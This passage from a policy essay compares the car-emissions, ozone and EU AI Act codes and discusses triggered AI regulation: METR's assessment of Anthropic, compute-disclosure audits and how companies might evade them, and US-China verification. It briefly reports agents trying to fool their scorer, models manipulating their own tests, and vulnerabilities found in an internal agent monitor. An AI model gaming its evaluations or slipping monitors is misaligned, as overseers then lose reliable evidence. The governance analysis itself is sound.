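The annual reports gave a better warning than the tripwire. In 2004 the average CO2 emissions of ACEA's new cars fell by about 1.2 percent, but meeting the 2008 target required a fall of 3.3 percent in each remaining year. The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2006) called the growing gap a cause of concern. It also concluded that the carmakers had met all their obligations so far. This was correct because the main obligation was not due until 2008.

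The European Commission decided to legislate on the basis of a forecast, nearly two years before anyone could say that ACEA had broken its promise. In November 2006 a spokeswoman confirmed that the Commission would push for legislation, and ACEA objected publicly, according to IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006). The Commission made its formal decision on 7 February 2007, writing in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and that it would propose a law.

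In April 2009, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009*, which set an average of 130 grams for new cars, phased in from 2012 to 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, with a higher allowance for heavier cars. Individual targets dealt with free-riding, since under the 1998 promise only the association as a whole could miss the target. National authorities record every new car, the Commission calculates each manufacturer's average, and the manufacturer has three months to point out errors.

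A manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay, for every car it sold, €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. If it sold a million cars and was 5 grams over, it owed

(5 + 15 + 25 + 2 × 95) × 1,000,000 = €235 million

From 2019 every gram cost €95, which would have raised the bill to €475 million.

ACEA's manufacturers had achieved 73 percent of the reduction they promised. Their 2008 average was 152.3 grams, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010). The Japanese and Korean manufacturers had made similar promises for 2009 and came within 3 grams of their targets, partly because of the recession.

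ACEA's progress also sped up once a law was likely. Its average fell by 0.3 grams in 2006, 2.7 in 2007, 4.7 in 2008 and 7.2 in 2009. The threat model predicts this, but there were other causes. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the new fuel-saving models of 2008 to a combination of the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes. In 2009, the recession also changed what people bought.

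This is the clearest case of a measured target whose failure led to a law, and it still took 17 years to get from the promise to a limit in full force. Most of that time was spent waiting for the industry to do better, passing the law and giving manufacturers years to redesign their cars. Little of the delay came from statistical uncertainty, because the EU's 15 older members registered almost 14 million new cars in 2004, so chance hardly affected the average. OpenAI's log-perplexity data, by contrast, cover 13 models.

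Making the limit binding also gave manufacturers more reason to cut emissions in the official test rather than on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from under 10 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in 2015. An AI limit based on a test score would give developers the same incentive.

Politicians can loosen a binding limit too. The European Parliament's *CO2 emissions* explains that Parliament voted in May 2025 to let manufacturers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027 instead of complying every year. Euronews (2025) reported that in December, after pressure from the industry and some member states, the Commission proposed replacing the 100 percent cut required from 2035 with a 90 percent cut. But these changes required public proposals and votes, while an AI company can rewrite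 its safety policy by itself.

### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but international limits took much longer.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided a framework for research and further negotiation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about a third. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998.

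Governments agreed to binding limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The research flights that provided the decisive measurements were still under way over Antarctica when the negotiations ended. The hole made the danger vivid and urgent, but governments had not set a threshold of ozone loss that would trigger limits.

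In 1987, substitutes for CFCs were not yet on sale in large quantities, but governments had good reason to expect them, partly because a company expecting limits would invest in developing them. DuPont, an American company with about a quarter of the world market for CFCs, identified a replacement for one of them in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. It then suspended its research after Ronald Reagan became president, because regulation no longer seemed likely, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by campaigners. If so, the company behaved as the threat model predicts. The Rapid Transition Alliance says that American business opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont had developed alternatives.

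By 1986 DuPont had come to support international limits on CFCs, but in 1987 it still told Congress that there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". These positions were consistent because a US law would leave DuPont's foreign competitors unregulated, while a treaty would bind them too. Such a law was a real possibility because an environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs, and the settlement required a decision in 1987. Maxwell (1997) likewise argues that the threat of domestic regulation, DuPont's economic interests and public perceptions of the ozone hole shaped the international rules.

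Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how DuPont and its British competitor ICI helped shape their governments' negotiating positions. Industry representatives took part in the talks, and ADST counts this as one of the talks' strengths in its introduction to a US negotiator's recollections.

The basic science dated from 1974 and the first substitute from 1976, yet governments did not agree to limits in March 1985. Over the next two years, scientists reported the ozone hole, an American law became a threat, and substitutes came closer to the market. Nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, but the science alone had not been enough to produce an agreement on limits for more than a decade.

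The protocol's first limits were too weak to solve the problem. Its most useful feature was a way to tighten them:

| Decision | Limit on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996, with small exceptions |

The parties made these changes through adjustments, which tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. Expert panels review the science, substitutes and costs at least every four years. The parties can then adopt an adjustment by consensus or, if they can't reach it, by a two-thirds vote that meets added conditions. The new limit binds every party about six months after formal notice, without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

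So governments have accepted a limit that becomes stricter, which the naval powers never did. This was easier because substitutes were getting cheaper and the companies losing CFC sales could sell them. AI companies have no product that would earn them as much as a more capable model without adding to the risk. Without such a product, the United States or China would be letting other countries vote on limits to one of its most valuable industries, and would probably insist on a veto.

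The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which gave them a reason to join. Scientists can check compliance from outside a country by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. Detection took about six years, even though monitoring was good and nobody was supposed to be making the chemical.

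### Article 56 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models are broad, so the Act provides for a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to meet them. According to the text of Article 56 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If the drafters could not finish it by 2 August 2025, or the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead.

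The indicator here was whether an adequate code existed, not a measurement of AI. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office had to judge the code's adequacy together with a board of member states' representatives and publish the result. Companies helped draft the code but had no vote on whether it was adequate. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

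The drafters faced no penalty for missing the May deadline by ten weeks. They published the code on 10 July, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). The Commission and the board found the code adequate on 1 August, one day before the fallback became available. The code contains twelve commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

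The fallback may have helped to get the code finished, though a single case isn't enough to establish that. The threat was believable. Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission refused companies' requests to delay the Act's timetable. The approaching deadline could also have encouraged officials to approve a weak code rather than write rules themselves. The technology industry did not think the code was weak, however, and one of its trade associations called the burden disproportionate.

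Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. In the threat model, the probability of a mandate was already 100 percent, and companies were bargaining only over its details. This put the Commission in a much stronger position than it had with carmakers in 1998.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for new models on 2 August 2026, and will gain it for older ones a year later. In 2026 the Commission also used a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. The drafters published it on 10 June, and the Commission and the board had confirmed it as adequate by the end of July, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) notes that this time lawmakers did delay one of the labelling duties, from August to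 December 2026.

### Why the best measurement gave the slowest law

| | European cars | Ozone | EU AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Average emissions of new cars | Ozone loss and CFC use, with no agreed threshold | Whether an adequate code existed |
| Judge | The Commission, using national data | The parties, advised by experts | The AI Office and member states |
| Delay | Almost 11 years from promise to law, and 6 more to full force | Under 4 years from framework to a protocol in force | Ten weeks past the first deadline |
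| Enforcement | Payments per gram and per car | Trade restrictions and pressure from other parties | Fines under the AI Act |

The car agreement had by far the best indicator and took the longest to become law, partly because a missed target showed only that the carmakers were behind, and each year they could plausibly say they would catch up. The ozone negotiators, who had no number to wait for, settled for a modest first limit and corrected it as they learned more, much as Collingridge recommended. For AI, an agreement that starts weak but is easy to tighten may be more useful than a precise threshold that takes years to negotiate.

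In all three cases, some authority could credibly threaten regulation before the industry agreed to anything. The European Union could regulate every car or AI model sold in its market, including foreign ones. No authority could regulate CFCs worldwide, but the United States could regulate DuPont, the largest producer, which gave the company a reason to want a treaty.

No authority can impose a mandate on both American and Chinese AI companies, so threatening an international limit would put almost no pressure on them today. The ozone case suggests starting with national law. If Congress were close to passing speed limits for American developers, those developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a treaty that also covered their Chinese rivals. The Chinese companies would have no such reason unless Beijing was preparing its own limits.

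## Who would decide that a threshold has been crossed, and would rivals believe it?

The European Commission could tell that carmakers were falling behind because national authorities register every new car. Nobody outside an AI company keeps such a record of its models. The company holds the evidence and has reasons to withhold it, because a halt would be expensive, its methods are trade secrets, and bad news can frighten investors. A rival state also has reasons to doubt whatever the company or its government chooses to reveal.

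AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls the rival's doubt the assurance dilemma. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if a country is confident enough that its rival is also constrained.

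A company will show the most to people it trusts, but a rival government is least likely to believe those people. Choosing assessors who can see enough to decide whether a threshold has been crossed can therefore make rivals less likely to accept their finding.

### Four possible judges

| | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | None | Days, if it is looking |
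| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company allows | Fair, but the company can end the access | Weeks to months |
| A national institute | Complete, if a law requires it | Good towards the company, poor towards its own government | Probably months |
| An international panel | Little, unless a treaty requires more | Best, if rivals all have members | Probably the slowest |

National institutes differ a lot in their powers. China requires models to be registered and tested under a system that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as flexible and constantly evolving. Chinese officials can therefore demand evidence that American officials mostly have to request. This helps China supervise its own companies, but the United States would not trust the results China reported.

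In 2025, the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from many countries. The panel reviews existing research but has no right to see a company's unreleased models.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed test of an outside judge so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

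*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR relies on donations and takes no pay for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

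Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

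The interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for choices made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite its limits and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

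Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and the estimate was so close to it that it did little to settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic declared the threshold met four days after her post.

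### Two versions of the August report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

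The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the doubt, which readers most needed to know about with the estimate so close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, they crossed it almost four months before Anthropic announced a crossing.

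Outside review had been useful before. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and list what was missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that rival developers could use to speed up their own work.

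That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because a public account of how to speed up AI research would help everyone do it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can form their own views and notice when a company has picked a friendly evaluator. METR admitted that the November assessment fell well short of this standard.

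A Chinese official might still believe such a report, at least as a warning that an American company is speeding up, though a sceptical one might suspect hype before a share sale. A report that the same company had stopped would be much harder to believe if most of the evidence was missing. A treaty depends on reports that companies have stopped, and few governments would halt their own companies based on one with so little evidence. A second evaluator, chosen by someone else, could partly remedy this by reviewing the same secret material and publishing only whether it agrees.

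### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic changed the terms during METR's work. In September, Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators, who check its compliance, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access.

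*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can insist on redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

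This is a real improvement on the older terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed an entire review. A review that METR published on 20 October still followed those terms, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions. It is less clear that the new terms would have saved the evidence missing in November, since Anthropic's October announcement gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly.

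Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live system, but METR has not verified this, Bot Mutiny reports. The other signatories of the White House accord have promised an outside auditor by the end of December, but the auditor need not work on site.

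Bank supervision is the model for all this. American regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question staff throughout the year. These examiners have much more power than METR, because the law requires banks to show them their records and their agency can order a bank to change. METR can publish a report, but it has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

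Bank regulators also have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. A senior American examiner can't take a paid job at a bank within a year of leaving the agency that supervised it. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a role at the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. This was sensible, but METR had to devise the safeguard itself.

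Even strong supervisors can fail to act on what they see. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the problems but didn't force the bank to fix them in time. Embedded evaluators could easily end up in the same position if no one is required to act on their warnings.

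### Checking what the chips are doing

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants to make that check routine. He argues that nearly every kind of pacing short of switching off the chips needs it, because a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

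Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the disclosures would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours and, depending on the type of job, who started it, which model and data it used, and which other jobs or agents it launched.
2. The company converts different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities. Idle chips have a category of their own.
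3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the example of a company that isn't pacing, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the compute, and another 2 percent serves customers whose conversations are used for training. Serving other customers takes 19 percent, 7 percent sits idle, and other research and misuse filters take 4 percent each.

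The random sample is more powerful than it looks. Suppose a company has mislabelled some capabilities research, and that it makes up 2 percent of the compute in the supposedly harmless category. The chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects is a mislabelled one is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent

After six reports with fresh samples, or about three months, the chance of detection is about 97 percent. This assumes that an auditor who sees such a project recognises it, which depends on the project being described honestly.

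The sample can't reveal computers that are missing from the log. Lifland therefore gives the auditor the separate task of verifying that no hidden compute exists. An auditor could compare the log with the company's chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts. A company might still rent chips through a partner, or use another company's AI system to do its research.

Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would attack it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under attack. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company with a million Nvidia H100 chips could misuse 60,000 of them undetected. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would take about seven weeks to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California's SB 53 counts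 a model as a frontier model. Auditing with a 6 percent error could therefore show that a company has moved most of its compute out of research, but not that it has trained no new frontier model.

Dean and Larsen list other weaknesses. They can't draw a clear line between capabilities research and other research. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their data, so the log has no transcripts of their work. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without the leaders' knowledge. A company might also drift into labelling work favourably or running it on outside computers without anyone explicitly lying. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel such as financial filings, where a chief executive could be liable for a false figure and so would have good reason to check it.

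### How the judges should vote

Even with good evidence, a panel needs a rule for turning its members' opinions into a decision. Suppose five assessors review a model. Each is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, and their errors are independent. An automatic rule would be triggered by a single test instead of a panel, and that test is also right 80 percent of the time.

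| Rule | False alarm, if the model is below the threshold | Missed crossing, if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 6% |
| Unanimity (all five must vote for the measure) | 0.03% | 67% |
| Reverse consensus (the measure applies unless all five vote against it) | 67% | 0.03% |

Majority voting does well because the assessors correct each other's mistakes. Reverse consensus almost never misses a crossing but raises many false alarms. If the panel made 100 reviews and the model had crossed the threshold in ten of them, reverse consensus would miss about 0.6 fewer crossings than majority voting but raise about 55 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed crossing is nearly 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Many governments would say it isn't worthwhile if each alarm halts all frontier training, but it might well be if each alarm only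 triggers an extra round of tests.

These figures hold only if the assessors are honest and independent. If a company hides its best model, all five assessors will be wrong together, and a majority vote will be no more reliable than a single test.

Members may also vote in their own country's interest. If one of the five always votes against the measure, unanimity becomes impossible, and majority voting misses 18 percent of crossings instead of 6 percent. Reverse consensus still misses less than 1 percent, because no country can protect its companies alone. The Iran snapback had a similar advantage, since deadlock restored the sanctions. But if one member always votes for the measure, reverse consensus applies it every time. A country could use that power to hold back a rival's companies indefinitely.

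Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has used reverse consensus, under which a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. The members have never done so. The United States instead resisted rulings by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A country that loses can now stall a ruling by appealing it, because no one can hear the appeal. An AI panel would therefore need a rule for filling its vacancies.

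An automatic rule is the fastest option and avoids both bad votes and vacant seats, but the parties would then argue about the test instead. The same Anthropic data gave an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on the analysis, so the parties would have to agree on the method before anyone knew whom it would favour.

### What the United States and China can check from home

Inspectors would make all of this easier. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a company would find it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run from inspectors who worked on site in laboratories and data centres and could question employees. Neither government seems close to admitting the other's inspectors to its AI companies.

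The first arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union managed without them. In 1972 the two countries agreed to rely mainly on satellites and other means of watching from outside, and not to interfere with each other's. This worked because the agreements limited things like missile silos, which a satellite can count. For AI, the picture is mixed:

| Question | Can a rival check it from outside? |
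|---|---|
| How many large data centres are there? | Mostly, from satellite images of buildings, cooling equipment and power lines |
| How much training could they do? | Roughly, from their electricity supply and records of chip sales |
| How capable are the released models? | Yes, by testing them |
| How capable are the unreleased models? | No, apart from leaks and espionage |
| What are the chips doing now? | No |
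| How much research does AI do? | No |

A site's electricity supply limits how much computing it can do. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, and in a month those chips could perform about 10^26 training operations. A rival who sees a 140-megawatt site can infer that chips of this kind couldn't do much more than that there, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Small sites connected by fast networks would be harder to find and count.

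Released models are easier to test when the developer publishes the weights, as several Chinese companies do. An American laboratory can then test a Chinese model for as long as it likes, without asking permission. But a government worried about runaway research cares most about the models a company is using internally, which may be months away from release.

Each country could also inspect its own companies and exchange the results. To make those results harder to fake, a company could give the rival government a cryptographic fingerprint of its compute logs every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs, but it would no longer match them if the company later altered an entry, for example after an accusation. This method wouldn't detect entries that were already false when the fingerprint was made.

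In November 2026 a team of Chinese and Western researchers discussed verification through oversight, proofs and the computing infrastructure itself, presenting these as complementary (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also want the two countries to develop them in a way that both can trust, which matters because neither will rely on a monitoring device that the other built alone.

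For now, the US and China could check fairly well whether the other was keeping to a limit on the number and size of data centres, but they could hardly check whether it had crossed a threshold for log-perplexity or automated research. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) combines several verification methods in a scenario that starts after a warning shot. Better tools will take time to build, so if the two governments waited for a warning shot before starting, they would probably have to rely on satellites and each other's word when they most needed those tools.

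## What would an AI treaty with built-in triggers say?

Before a warning shot, governments could agree on a treaty text and build tools for checking compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of an international anti-money-laundering body, wants rivals to agree on which signs should make them slow down. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty whose limits apply from the first day. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a broad convention whose details governments fill in later.

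| | Indicator | Judge | Consequence | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits of models above a compute threshold | National AI safety institutes | The developer's government makes it pause | Not specified |
| Agreed brakes (Wagman) | Warning signs, such as AI doing more AI research | Panels of public and private experts | Developers slow or pause specified work | Presumably when safeguards catch up |
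| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Size of training runs and chip clusters | A coalition led by the United States and China | A ban on large runs from the start | When experts agree that alignment methods work, among other conditions |
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Left to later protocols | An institution that the convention creates | Left to later protocols | Usually withdrawal on notice |

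### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty would use training compute only to decide which models need a closer look. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the number and revise it. Earlier proposals put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. Above the threshold, the process would go like this:

1. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings examine it during development, at intervals the institutes approve.
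2. Accredited private firms audit the developer's security, its risk management and its attitude to safety.
3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the risk stays below a set level.
4. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, the governments that signed the treaty ensure that development pauses.

This test leaves a gap for models whose risk is uncertain. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause the model only if the institutes determine that it does. Real cases have tended to fall into this gap. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, and OpenAI at first said much the same about Astra's cyber capability.

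If the treaty lets development continue when test results are inconclusive, a developer gains by making them inconclusive. But a sentence requiring development to stop in that case could turn a fairly mild treaty into something close to a ban. Britain's institute has acknowledged that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so the rule could halt almost every model above the threshold.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI.

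Each institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. The others would then have to accept its results, and rivals have little reason to do so. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. Letting a rival's testers repeat some of the model tests would also make sense.

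The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. It makes no exception for an international laboratory, unlike several earlier proposals that would let one joint project train models larger than anyone else is allowed to. Such a project might be under less pressure to rush, but it would still be doing the riskiest work.

Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments might not act until concrete harm has occurred. In the meantime, they would start with measures that need no treaty, including compulsory incident reports, security audits and a requirement that cloud companies know who their largest customers are.

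### Agreeing on when to brake

Wagman doubts that the United States and China will soon agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. She thinks they don't need to, because neither gains from losing control of an AI system or from a biological catastrophe. They could leave the normal speed of development alone and agree on the signs that it has become dangerous:

- AI systems quickly take over more of AI research.
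- Models get better at manipulating their own tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
- A developer's use of compute rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt methods that make it harder for people to see what their systems are doing.

If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before reaching it.

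Governments should find a treaty with built-in triggers easier to sign than a permanent limit on the speed of AI development, because it requires little of them until the warning signs appear. That advantage had shrunk by December 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to fool their scorer. A government that signed now would have to expect to slow development soon.

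The list has no thresholds, and "faster than safeguards can keep up" is hard to turn into one. One way is to compare two lengths of time. Using the invented treaty's 100 research tasks, developers would brake when

doubling time × log₂(dangerous score / current score) < time that safeguards need

If the danger begins at 80 tasks and scores double every four months, a system that completes 40 is four months from the danger point. Developers should therefore brake at 40 if safeguards need four months, and at about 17 if they need nine. A government that wanted to carry on could gain five months by claiming that its safeguards needed four months instead of nine.

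For enforcement, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) proposes panels of government and industry experts that would assess both companies and states. Those that met the criteria would get market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman's model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members review countries' rules against money laundering and publish lists of the countries that fall short. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks treat listed countries as risky, which gives those countries a strong reason to reform.

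This pressure works less well on powerful countries. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Wagman accepts that an AI agreement would first need an understanding between the United States and China, with a larger group such as the G20 adding pressure later.

### A ban from the first day

The MIRI draft would prohibit every new training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, which avoids most arguments about whether a particular model is dangerous. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could do smaller runs freely. Existing AI services could continue, but nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

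The coalition would also find and track AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost five years to perform 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but it would have to run for years to break the ban.

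Better algorithms would gradually make a run of 10^24 operations more dangerous, so the draft also restricts some AI research. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers were working on.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for this agreement. They also list serious costs, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, and some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the system. They think going without an agreement would be worse, and they include a plan to phase it in.

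### A framework with later protocols

Villalobos and Maas worry that separate treaties on different AI problems would leave a patchwork of rules. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, they propose that governments first sign a convention with general duties, then add specific ones in protocols. To keep the convention from staying vague, governments would list the likely protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them, and set up the institution that checks compliance. Countries that joined could get market access and a share of AI's benefits.

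This method has a mixed record. The ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol in two and a half years. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, was not adopted until 1997 and did not take effect until 2005. A framework on AI would be more useful if it named the indicators and appointed the judges at the outset, because a later protocol could then add a threshold without reopening everything else.

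### More reporting, then a wait

When an indicator reaches its threshold, governments that don't want to ban large training runs outright need milder measures they can order. The mildest is more reporting, which could include monthly test scores, the compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose, and reports from cloud companies on customers who use a lot of compute. This wouldn't slow development, but it would shorten the detection delay.

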